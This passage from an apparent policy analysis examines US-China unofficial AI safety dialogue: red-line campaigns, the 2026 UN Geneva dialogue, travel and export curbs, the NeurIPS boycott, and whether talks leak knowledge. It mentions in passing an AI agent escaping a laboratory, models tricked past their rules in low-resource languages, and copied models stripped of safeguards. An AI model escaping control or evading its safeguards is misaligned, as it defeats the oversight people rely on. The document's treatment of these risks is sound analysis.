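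A vote like this gives other governments a public record to compare with what diplomats say in private. Campaigners also collect these records. In 2020 Human Rights Watch, which then coordinated the coalition, published the positions of 97 countries. China had said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. An American official who had heard only that China supported a ban would have badly overestimated what China was offering, especially because Chinese experts define an unacceptable weapon so narrowly.

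The campaign has been better at getting governments to state their positions than at changing those positions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026, but in July of that year he was still calling for controls.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines used similar methods on a shorter timetable. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and on ways to enforce those limits. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced it at the General Assembly. Less than four weeks before the deadline, the United States and China have not publicly agreed on such a list. The appeal that Singapore, the European Union and others made in September 2026 comes closest, but neither government joined it.

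Campaigners also disagree with scientists about what to prohibit. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety want to forbid dangerous abilities, such as self-copying. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), produced by five coalitions, starts from human rights law. Its list includes AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, but also mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI systems that enable lethal force. Beijing would probably see a ban on mass surveillance as an attack on its political system. Washington would resist the limits on force, since in June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A longer list may be justified, but it gives each government more reasons to suspect that the others want to weaken it.

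### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Most governments have no leading AI company and take no part in US-China talks. AI Safety Connect, a non-governmental organiser, tries to include some of them by holding meetings at AI summits and at the UN. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises AI Safety Connect's panel in New Delhi that February. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared AI rules to the distance aircraft must keep on a runway, which regulators set only after much testing and simulation. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards have no practical effect unless an agency can enforce them.

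Poorer countries could help reduce misperception because they use both American and Chinese models. Campaigners there are preparing their own safety report, which will cover problems such as models being easier to trick into breaking their rules in languages with little training data. If a Kenyan laboratory found that an American and a Chinese model both failed this way in Swahili, neither government could easily dismiss the result as its rival's propaganda.

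The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave these countries their largest platform. The General Assembly had created it by consensus the year before, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Consultations by theme, by region and online began in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Civil society sent more of them than any other group, and over half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). More than 500 of the submissions included requests for the process to continue after July, IT-Online reports.

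Governments, unlike most other groups, had put capacity-building ahead of safety. This is understandable, because a ministry with no computing power and few engineers can do little about an unsafe model from abroad. Aneja and Gupta object that the UN assumes more access to AI is good without asking who profits from spreading it.

The result looks closer to the governments' order of priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks, the gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the programme's four themes, but it is not on this list. Governments may have ignored the submissions, or they may have disagreed most about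 safety.

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend as a private individual. The five coalitions welcomed the event but reported few opportunities for direct contact with governments, and asked the UN to help people from poorer countries obtain visas. At a workshop the day after, some groups said they had not been able to take part and that some consultations were "more monologue than dialogue", according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly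 because of language barriers.

Companies had easier access to governments that summer. In June the heads of several AI companies had a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries. The Global South Alliance had already asked the UN, in its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), not to group civil society with other non-state groups that have more power and access. Civil society groups and universities held their own meeting in Geneva on 8 July. It drew 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

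The dialogue was a weak way to correct what Washington and Beijing believe about each other. The United States had only a low-level presence. Brookings reports that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and economic growth, so Aneja and Gupta go too far when they write of the country's absence. Military AI and domestic surveillance, two of the subjects on which the two governments most distrust each other, hardly came up. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

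### What independence means in each country

Under a Chinese law in force since 2017, an American charity that wanted to do in mainland China what Sanders did in Washington would have to register an office with the police or work through a Chinese partner. To register, it must find a Chinese state body willing to supervise it. If it works through a partner instead, the partner must report each temporary activity to the police. Chinese organisations may not take money from a foreign group that has neither registered an office nor had its activities reported. The law also forbids foreign groups to engage in or fund political activities, but does not define them.

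The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between research institutes in science and engineering, to separate rules. An American computer scientist can therefore hold a workshop at Tsinghua on testing AI agents without going through this system, but a campaign group would have to go through it to discuss the same agents with Chinese citizens. This is a large part of why scientists and former officials dominate US-China contact on AI.

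Chinese groups face their own limits. A non-profit usually needs a state sponsor before it can register and a separate permit before it can raise money from the public, so some groups register as companies instead. Others have close ties to the state from the start. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts present to foreigners as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, grew out of concerns among a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks among the association's founding members. The association can get a message to officials who would never read a letter from a campaign group, but it is unlikely to embarrass them.

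Concordia AI is more independent than that, because it says it takes no government money. It still needs the state's tolerance, and it works with state institutions such as Shanghai AI Lab. For a Chinese think tank or charity, independence mostly means freedom to choose its research and publish unwelcome technical findings, not freedom to campaign against Party policy. American readers should therefore give some weight to what Concordia AI reports about models and experts, but very little to the fact that it does not criticize the Chinese government.

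Chinese officials have their own doubts about American groups. In December 2019 Beijing announced sanctions on Human Rights Watch, the National Endowment for Democracy and three other organisations, which it accused of supporting unrest in Hong Kong. The Endowment is legally private but gets nearly all its money from Congress, and the Chinese foreign ministry calls it a front for the American government. Human Rights Watch takes no government money, so when Chinese officials treat the two alike, they either misperceive Human Rights Watch or pretend to. Human Rights Watch published the best catalogue of national positions on autonomous weapons the year after Beijing announced the sanctions.

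Ties to industry are easier to document. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are general donors, and says donations do not influence its findings. The Future of Life Institute helped sponsor AI Safety Connect's week in New Delhi. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls on China. A suspicious reader in Beijing could see a campaign to slow down AI as a way to protect the American lead. But Tallinn told the New Delhi panel that the main danger was the race inside the leading laboratories, which are mostly American, and that investors no longer had much influence over them.

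American groups can publicly oppose their own government and the companies it favours. This makes them more credible abroad, but it also makes the pressure uneven. A campaign for a pause can win over senators, voters and engineers in the United States, while in China it has to persuade the leadership. If the campaign succeeds only in the United States, Chinese leaders may learn that Americans are sincere about safety, but American officials may conclude that the campaign helped China.

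### More than official meetings?

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argued after the first official talks in Geneva that unofficial talks could "play an even more effective role". They thought unofficial talks were more flexible and could include scientists and companies, but complained that existing ones drew mostly on foreign policy and military professionals. Events over the next two years partly supported their argument. The two governments stopped discussing AI risks, but exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies stayed fairly active, according to Geopolitechs.

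Civil society groups can stay active without achieving more. Xu and Sun wanted unofficial talks to push the official ones forward, because only governments can answer a warning about an escaped agent or change an export rule. Aneja and Gupta make a similar complaint about the UN. Campaigners and researchers have documented many of AI's harms for years, and Aneja and Gupta think action is now needed more than new forums. Non-governmental groups do better than official meetings at maintaining contact, following a rival's debate and including countries that the great powers leave out.

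Publicity may also backfire, because officials who have attacked an idea in public find it harder to accept later. Before the Sanders panel, Fox News described Tsinghua as funded by the Communist Party and pointed to Xue's position on a ministry-backed committee. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too.

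None of this proves that the panel hardened anyone's position, since the critics may have held the same views the week before. The panel gave both critics and supporters an occasion to state their views. Tegmark spoke there of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), meaning that left-wing and nationalist Americans now shared his alarm about AI. The panel did not prompt the official talks either, since a Treasury official had already said on 24 April, five days before it, that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. Bessent's public criticism did not stop him from opening the American side of those talks himself in September.

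## How does state competition keep people from meeting, speaking freely and being heard?

The two Chinese experts on Bernie Sanders's panel joined online. A leading engineer from a Chinese AI company who wanted to attend such an event in person would now probably need his government's permission to leave the country. He might also have trouble getting an American visa, and he would have to consider which remarks could get him into trouble at home. Afterwards, the Americans he met would need to find an official willing to listen. News reports and published rules document most of these obstacles well. There is much less evidence of their effect on unofficial dialogue, and a good deal of it is participants' impressions.

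### Getting into the same room

China first discouraged its AI specialists from visiting the United States and later began to control their travel everywhere. At the end of February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress or be detained as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at American request. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province gave the warnings, but there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

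By May 2026 some of these people needed approval before any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the requirement covers founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the requirement covers.

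China did publish a separate set of rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Officials can now stop citizens who have broken the regulations on importing and exporting technology from leaving the country. They can also bar people who engaged in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after their return. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore calls the terms vague and expects outsiders to learn what they mean only from actual cases.

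None of these reports names an AI dialogue that lost a participant. The rules are more likely to change who comes than to stop meetings. Policy scholars still travel. In the summer of 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University shared a stage in Geneva with David Edelman, an American member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. But the approval rule targets the people who build China's best models, who could best explain what those models can do. After the official talks of 2024, the Americans complained that this kind of expert had been missing.

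Americans have had trouble getting meetings in China too. In July 2026, members of Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. They met officials, think-tank experts and business people, but some of China's leading technology companies would not see them. Analysts thought Beijing had become more selective about contacts on AI, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The companies may also have had their own reasons, since the commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and Washington was then accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

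The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the refusals "a data point". They are weak evidence, because even a company with nothing to hide had good reasons to refuse. The visit is a documented case in which Americans wanted to ask Chinese companies about AI and could not, although it was not Track 2. Visa disputes can also affect purely official meetings. Dang (2026) reported in *US delegation snubs Apec meeting in Macau* that Washington kept senior officials away from an Asia-Pacific tourism meeting in Macau in June 2026 over China's visa requirements.

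Scientists in the United States point to visa restrictions on Chinese researchers and to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ended in 2022. The programme came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he sees very few collaborations between the two countries, if any, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

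The publication record partly supports Ren's impression. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million papers and found that Chinese-American partnership in AI peaked in 2019. But the share of joint papers can fall without any drop in their number if the total number of papers grows. The pandemic also began soon after the peak, so government restrictions on collaboration may not explain all of the decline.

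### The NeurIPS boycott

A dispute in March 2026 shows how a legal mistake can damage scientific contact even after the people responsible correct it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main meetings for AI researchers, and in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there. An American foundation runs the conference and must obey American sanctions law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that the law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, which Americans may not provide to anyone on a list of "Specially Designated Nationals".

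On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that linked to a much broader government database, which included Huawei and other large Chinese companies. Anyone who followed the link would have thought NeurIPS had banned them all. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days later, and other Chinese societies joined it. NeurIPS (2026) then apologised, corrected the link and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

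On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for money to attend the conference. It also said it would not count papers from NeurIPS 2026 in its evaluations of scientists' work, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). By mid-April it had not reversed these decisions. The loss of funding is documented, but the number of scientists who stayed away is less certain. One scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers in case colleagues at home thought it "politically incorrect".

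Organisers of unofficial dialogue could run into the same law. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reports that the United States has imposed sanctions on hundreds of Chinese universities and companies. Many of these sanctions only limit what technology an organisation can buy, and an American think tank may still invite its staff. If the organisation is on the stricter list, even paying for a speaker's hotel room could be illegal. A cautious lawyer may advise against inviting anyone from either kind of organisation.

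American cuts may also leave fewer people able to take part in later dialogues. Washington ended its Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong in 2020, and in late 2025 it halted federal funding for area studies and language programmes at universities. *China opens door to 100,000 American students* (Chen, 2026) reported that nearly 15,000 Americans studied in China around 2012 and fewer than 2,000 in 2026. Xi has invited 100,000 over the next five years, or 20,000 a year, ten times the present number. But many students believe that time in China would later disqualify them from a security clearance. Chinese restrictions on foreign charities make it harder for private donors to replace the lost funding.

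### What participants can say

Participants who reach the meeting still have to keep some information secret. Since May 2024, China's revised secrets law has required state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. Participants from Chinese companies and American AI laboratories have usually promised to keep unpublished research confidential, and former American officials have to protect the classified information they saw in government.

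Export controls can restrict knowledge as well as goods. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it plans to ban or restrict. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restrictions would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

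The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for fields such as national defence, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The government took comments until 15 November. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reports that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the announcement, even those already under way.

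Participants would still have plenty to talk about. Published research and open-source technology are exempt, and Okaz's *الصين تتحرك لتقييد تصدير 23 تقنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised easier treatment for joint research and international cooperation. Registration applies to transfers of ownership, licences and changes of control, so a scientist should be free to explain a published safety test at a Track 2 meeting, though she might not be free to email an American colleague the unpublished code that makes a leading Chinese model refuse dangerous requests. The ranking rule could even bring a laboratory under the controls partly for making one of the world's safest models.

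Since September, Chinese citizens who break the export rules can also lose the right to leave the country. Because so little is known about how officials will apply either set of rules, a careful engineer may say less than the law allows. This is hard to document because an organiser cannot tell what a participant left out.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's most powerful models. The department later lifted the restriction, KSL reports. While it applied, a Chinese scientist, even one in California, could not have helped run a joint safety test on either model.

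Public writing gives a rough idea of how far each side criticises its own government. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) contains short essays by four people at Chinese institutions and three at American ones. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes that the idea of a race with China helps to prevent regulation in the United States, and that neither country gives enough priority to the full range of safety concerns. None of the Chinese contributors criticises Beijing so directly, although one suggests that it open more industries to foreign investors. They may agree with their government, and they might be franker in private.

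Some Chinese technologists are frank even in public. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, says that "sometimes they say what they think". In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he says that leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their lack of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up. These admissions suggest that self-censorship is far from complete, although complaining about a chip shortage carries little risk because it also helps Beijing argue against American export controls.

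### Chips and copied models

Disputes between the two governments also affect what participants are willing to discuss. The Geneva talks of May 2024 are the best-documented case, because both governments gave their own accounts of the clash (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

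The suspicion has a practical basis, because safety agreements and chip controls often depend on the same information. American experts checking a promise to limit large training runs would want to know how many chips a Chinese laboratory has and how heavily it uses them. The Commerce Department would want the same figures to find out whether its controls are working, so a Chinese engineer who helped the experts would also be helping the department. An agreement to freeze training at present levels would also preserve the American lead, whether or not that was the intention.

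Some American arguments for dialogue could make the suspicion worse. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that official talks on AI let Washington see where China is going and how. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade Americans who distrust contact with Beijing, but a Chinese official who read it might decide to send only people who have little to reveal.

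The dispute over distillation, the copying of models through their outputs, gives American laboratories reason to be cautious. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale and deliberately stripping out their safeguards. The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. By September the administration was threatening sanctions, according to KPBS. Each country has accused the other of stealing its models' capabilities, AFP reports.

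These accusations make it difficult to have a useful discussion about how to detect the copying of models. An American engineer could explain how her company spots people who send its model thousands of questions in order to copy it. Her explanation could help an honest Chinese colleague protect his own model, but it could also help a copier avoid detection. Her company will probably tell her to say nothing, and the Chinese participants may take her silence to mean that the Americans are not serious about cooperating.

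People who organise or attend these talks say that the political atmosphere has made the talks harder. Thornton writes that it has been "extraordinarily difficult" to convene US-China discussions on AI. Xiao Qian argues that talk of a race makes sharing information politically sensitive and makes any proposal for cooperation look like a concession. Both are describing their own experience, and Xiao also has an interest in blaming the American idea of a race. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, however, told NPR that Chinese participants now say, for the first time in his experience, that they are behind in some areas but that AI is too important not to discuss.

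### Finding an official who will listen

Ryan Hass of Brookings, who once worked on China in the White House, says he has heard scepticism about Track 2 inside and outside government. Edelman, another former official, replied in their Brookings conversation that people in government do not have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, so they need outsiders to do them. But because officials can deny any connection with the results, they can also easily ignore them.

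Changes of government can also break the link. Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming team that they should continue the AI dialogue with China, and that they did not seem particularly interested. This is the outgoing side's account, and it concerns official talks. But a new American president replaces thousands of officials, including many who have learned from unofficial dialogues. Some later join the dialogues and bring useful knowledge of how their old departments work, although their contacts there gradually leave too.

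In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Within about a week of his remarks being published, Trump and Xi agreed to official talks. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. This fits Peter Haas's view that governments look for expert advice after a shock, but it also suggests that years of Track 2 meetings had not been enough to persuade most American officials.

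Only some participants have the impression that the Trump administration engages less with Track 2, and NPR's report gives no figures for how many meetings officials attended or how many briefings they asked for. Sullivan's story is consistent with that impression. The administration has had its own channel to Beijing on AI since September 2026, so it may need the unofficial ones less. Chen also mentions cuts to important government research units, which would leave fewer people in Washington to read what participants bring back.

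### The governments' reasons

Beijing's travel rules are mainly meant to stop valuable knowledge from leaving the country. Officials became more worried when the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders from leaving while they investigated. The commerce ministry gave a different reason for its draft export list, saying it wants to keep AI under human control and stop non-state attackers from using it against critical infrastructure and government systems.

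The US government says it wants to prevent economic espionage and stop Chinese companies from copying American models and removing their safeguards. American universities have ended or reviewed partnerships with Chinese universities because of possible links to the Chinese military. The two governments have similar fears, which are understandable because an engineer can take knowledge of a valuable training method abroad.

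These reasons justify controls on model weights, source code and unpublished training methods better than they justify limits on discussing accidents. They also give weak support to some of the travel rules. An engineer's daughter, for example, is unlikely to reveal a training method on holiday, though a government might still want to control her travel if it feared that the family would emigrate.

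### What organisers have tried

Neutral venues solve only part of the problem. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams meet in Munich, nobody needs an American or Chinese visa, but a Chinese engineer on the government's list still needs permission to go. Meeting in China avoids this but exposes the Americans to more of the risk. In June 2026, according to the US government, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province. The authorities later said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law. Video calls require no travel, but participants have to assume that somebody may be recording.

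Private sessions protect people from the press and from public anger at home. They offer less protection from a participant's own government, because anyone else in her delegation can report what she said. The organisers' promise of confidentiality will not reassure her much if she fears that a colleague will report her.

Official approval deals with that fear more directly. Once both presidents have said their countries should discuss AI incidents, a Chinese scholar who discusses them with Americans is following her government's policy. Sarah Beran planned to use whatever Trump and Xi said together in September as a starting point for her organisation's next meeting. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies writes that high-level contact stops without a push from the presidents. But approval may narrow the conversation, since people will feel safer discussing the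 subjects their leaders named. Approval can also disappear quickly. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group warns that a relationship driven by leaders could become volatile again at one leader's whim.

Organisers also try to bring the same people back. Participants who meet repeatedly can learn to tell when a colleague is giving the official line and when he is giving his own view. Edelman says that mutual interest has kept the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue going for seven years despite a lack of mutual trust. According to Tech Policy Press, the series was still producing results in 2026, including a report on the dangers of AI in the hands of non-state actors.

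Travel approvals make it harder to keep the same people in a dialogue. Suppose a Chinese team has six members and each gets permission for 80% of meetings. If the decisions are independent, all six will attend only about 26% of the time (0.8^6), and the full team will make three meetings in a row less than 2% of the time. In practice, the authorities may approve or refuse everyone together, depending on relations with Washington. The team would then stay intact but might be absent during a crisis, when it could help most.

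The Brookings-Tsinghua series has used neutral venues, private sessions and a stable membership, and it has lasted through a pandemic and two changes of American president. This shows that a dialogue can survive such disruptions, but not that the same methods would keep other dialogues going, because series that fail usually leave fewer records to compare it with.

Scott Kennedy, whose dialogue on economics includes AI, thinks unofficial talks have limits however well they are organised. In September 2026, shortly before the official talks began, he told NPR that the moment called for leadership but he saw "a vacuum". He said unofficial talks could buy time, redirect discussions and prepare for new official contact, but could not supply that leadership or solve the largest problems on their own. The two governments have since provided some of it through their official dialogue. They also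 control the exit permits and visas that a Chinese engineer would need to travel and explain how an AI agent escaped from his laboratory.

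## Could dialogue help a rival or create false trust?

If the Chinese engineer gets his permits and explains how the agent escaped, his American listeners could use the explanation to secure their own test networks, but someone could also use it to build an agent that escapes more easily. Critics of dialogue fear that a rival will gain dangerous or valuable knowledge, learn how strong the other side is, win time or concessions, or mislead well-meaning experts. Most of these critics are concerned with official talks, and only some of their arguments apply to unofficial ones.

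### Leaking dangerous or valuable knowledge

Chris McGuire, who led policy on US-China AI relations at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees talks on AI safety as a chance to get technology it needs to catch up. He doesn't say how China would get the technology at a meeting. Guest and Williams (2024), who support dialogue, explain this most clearly in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

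Many safety methods also make a model more useful. For example, companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models easier to steer. This makes accidents less likely, but it also makes the models more useful to their owners, which may include an army. An American who explained an unpublished method of this kind, hoping to prevent an accident in China, could end up helping the Chinese military.

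A country sometimes gains from making its rival's technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worked because both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the systems they protect.

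China also has easier ways to get American technology than through workshop discussions. McGuire lists chip smuggling and copying models through their outputs. Neither he nor Guest and Williams give an example of a Track 2 meeting that leaked a useful method. An engineer with no stake in a dialogue could check for leaks by comparing its notes with published research. If nearly everything in the notes was already public, the meetings leaked little, but if participants regularly described unpublished training methods, McGuire would be right to worry, even if nobody could trace where the methods went.

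### Revealing how capable each side is

A participant can also reveal how good her country's AI is without explaining how it works, either deliberately, to build trust, or by accident. Guest and Williams point out that a listener can infer a lot from the choice of subject. If an American mentions that a laboratory has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, a Chinese listener may conclude that the models are close to having it. If the Americans talk mostly about cyberattacks, he may conclude that their unreleased models have become better at hacking. If either conclusion is wrong, the meeting has created a misperception.

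If he is right, his government can invest in attacking a weakness it has learned about, or avoid competing where the other side is strong. It may also act more boldly once it is surer what the other side can do.

Some former American officials favor dialogue for the same reason critics oppose it, which is that each side learns about the other's AI. Jeannette Chu, for example, argues that dialogue shows Americans China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities in AI.

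Who learns more depends partly on what each side already publishes. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A frank Chinese engineer could therefore tell Americans a good deal that hasn't been published. Both sides can gain if the meeting corrects an overestimate, since a government that overrates its rival will race as if that rival were stronger than it is. Guest and Williams suspect that governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, because security agencies plan for the worst. They add that ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, which suggests underestimation.

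It isn't clear whether accurate knowledge of a rival's progress makes a technology race safer. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races. In one, developers who know more about each other's progress create more danger. In the other, more knowledge increases the danger only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of getting the technology first. Both models treat each developer as a single, calculating actor, which real laboratories and governments are not.

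The best evidence that dialogue helps a rival would be a government's behaviour after a meeting, such as starting a programme aimed at a weakness that a participant had mentioned. Intelligence agencies may know of such cases, but they have good reasons not to publish them. Until they do, the objection is plausible when participants know about unreleased systems and weak when they are professors discussing published ones.

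### Winning time, or chips

Seth Center led the State Department's delegation to the Geneva talks in 2024. He says the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", according to WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He thinks Beijing may now see American alarm about AI as an opportunity, because Chinese companies can keep selling their models around the world while Americans argue about slowing down.

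American diplomats have long complained about how China uses talks. According to the article *MAD problem*, they point out that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. If Washington wants a dialogue more than Beijing does, Beijing can threaten to walk out and ask for something in return for staying.

The most discussed concession is access to chips, through the "chips for safety" bargain that Washington rejected in 2024. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) suggested an early version around the time of the Geneva talks, arguing that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risks would remove many of the reasons for export controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations went further in 2026. According to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, he called the controls "an act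 of aggression" that had failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and said Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. McGuire and Singer both oppose such a trade, though Singer supports talks.

The trade is lopsided because Washington can't take back a chip after delivery, while Beijing can break a promise at any time. Delivering the chips in stages would help. Suppose Washington sends them in 12 equal monthly shipments and needs three months to notice that Chinese laboratories have stopped their safety tests. It then loses three shipments rather than all 12. But if it never notices, it loses every shipment after the tests stop, so the bargain depends on being able to check. McGuire thinks any such agreement would be impossible to verify. Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful, though they say methods for verifying how a country uses its chips are still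 at an early stage. China would take a risk too, because a later US president could restore the controls after Chinese companies had changed their practices.

McGuire instead wants to tighten the controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits, and that a narrow dialogue on safety could run alongside the pressure. His model is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a crisis hotline and on nuclear testing nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

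One weakness of the analogy is that the missile crisis frightened both governments, while McGuire's pressure would mainly frighten Beijing, which could respond by racing harder, as the security dilemma predicts. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group also doubts that technical talks would survive if Washington publicly blamed China's progress on theft and loopholes. Scott Bessent is closer to McGuire on the value of a lead, and said in May 2026 that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

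Events have followed neither plan. In December 2025 Trump said that American companies could sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the sale. China got better chips without a published safety promise. Nine months later the official AI talks opened without export controls on their agenda, and with no published US concession on chips in return. This is only one case, and Beijing may still hope for concessions later, but it counts against the idea that Washington must make concessions to get talks.

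Supporters' answer is to avoid bargaining altogether. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". As Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains it, the two sides tell each other how they identify and reduce particular dangers, but neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. A rival therefore can't demand concessions in exchange for taking precautions. The drawback is that a government may accept some precautions, such as delaying a powerful model, only if its rival does the same, and parallel talks can't arrange that.

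The objection is much weaker against Track 2, whose participants cannot grant access to chips. They could still lobby at home for looser export controls, or officials could delay a new restriction to avoid spoiling a meeting. The records of export decisions would show whether this has happened. If officials repeatedly postponed controls for the sake of talks and China changed nothing in return, the critics would be right.

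### Persuading experts of something untrue

According to *MAD problem*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". A friendly week with Chinese colleagues may lead American scientists to treat assurances as evidence. If Fedasiuk is right, they could come home and sincerely vouch for a concern that Beijing doesn't share, much as their predecessors vouched for the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk.

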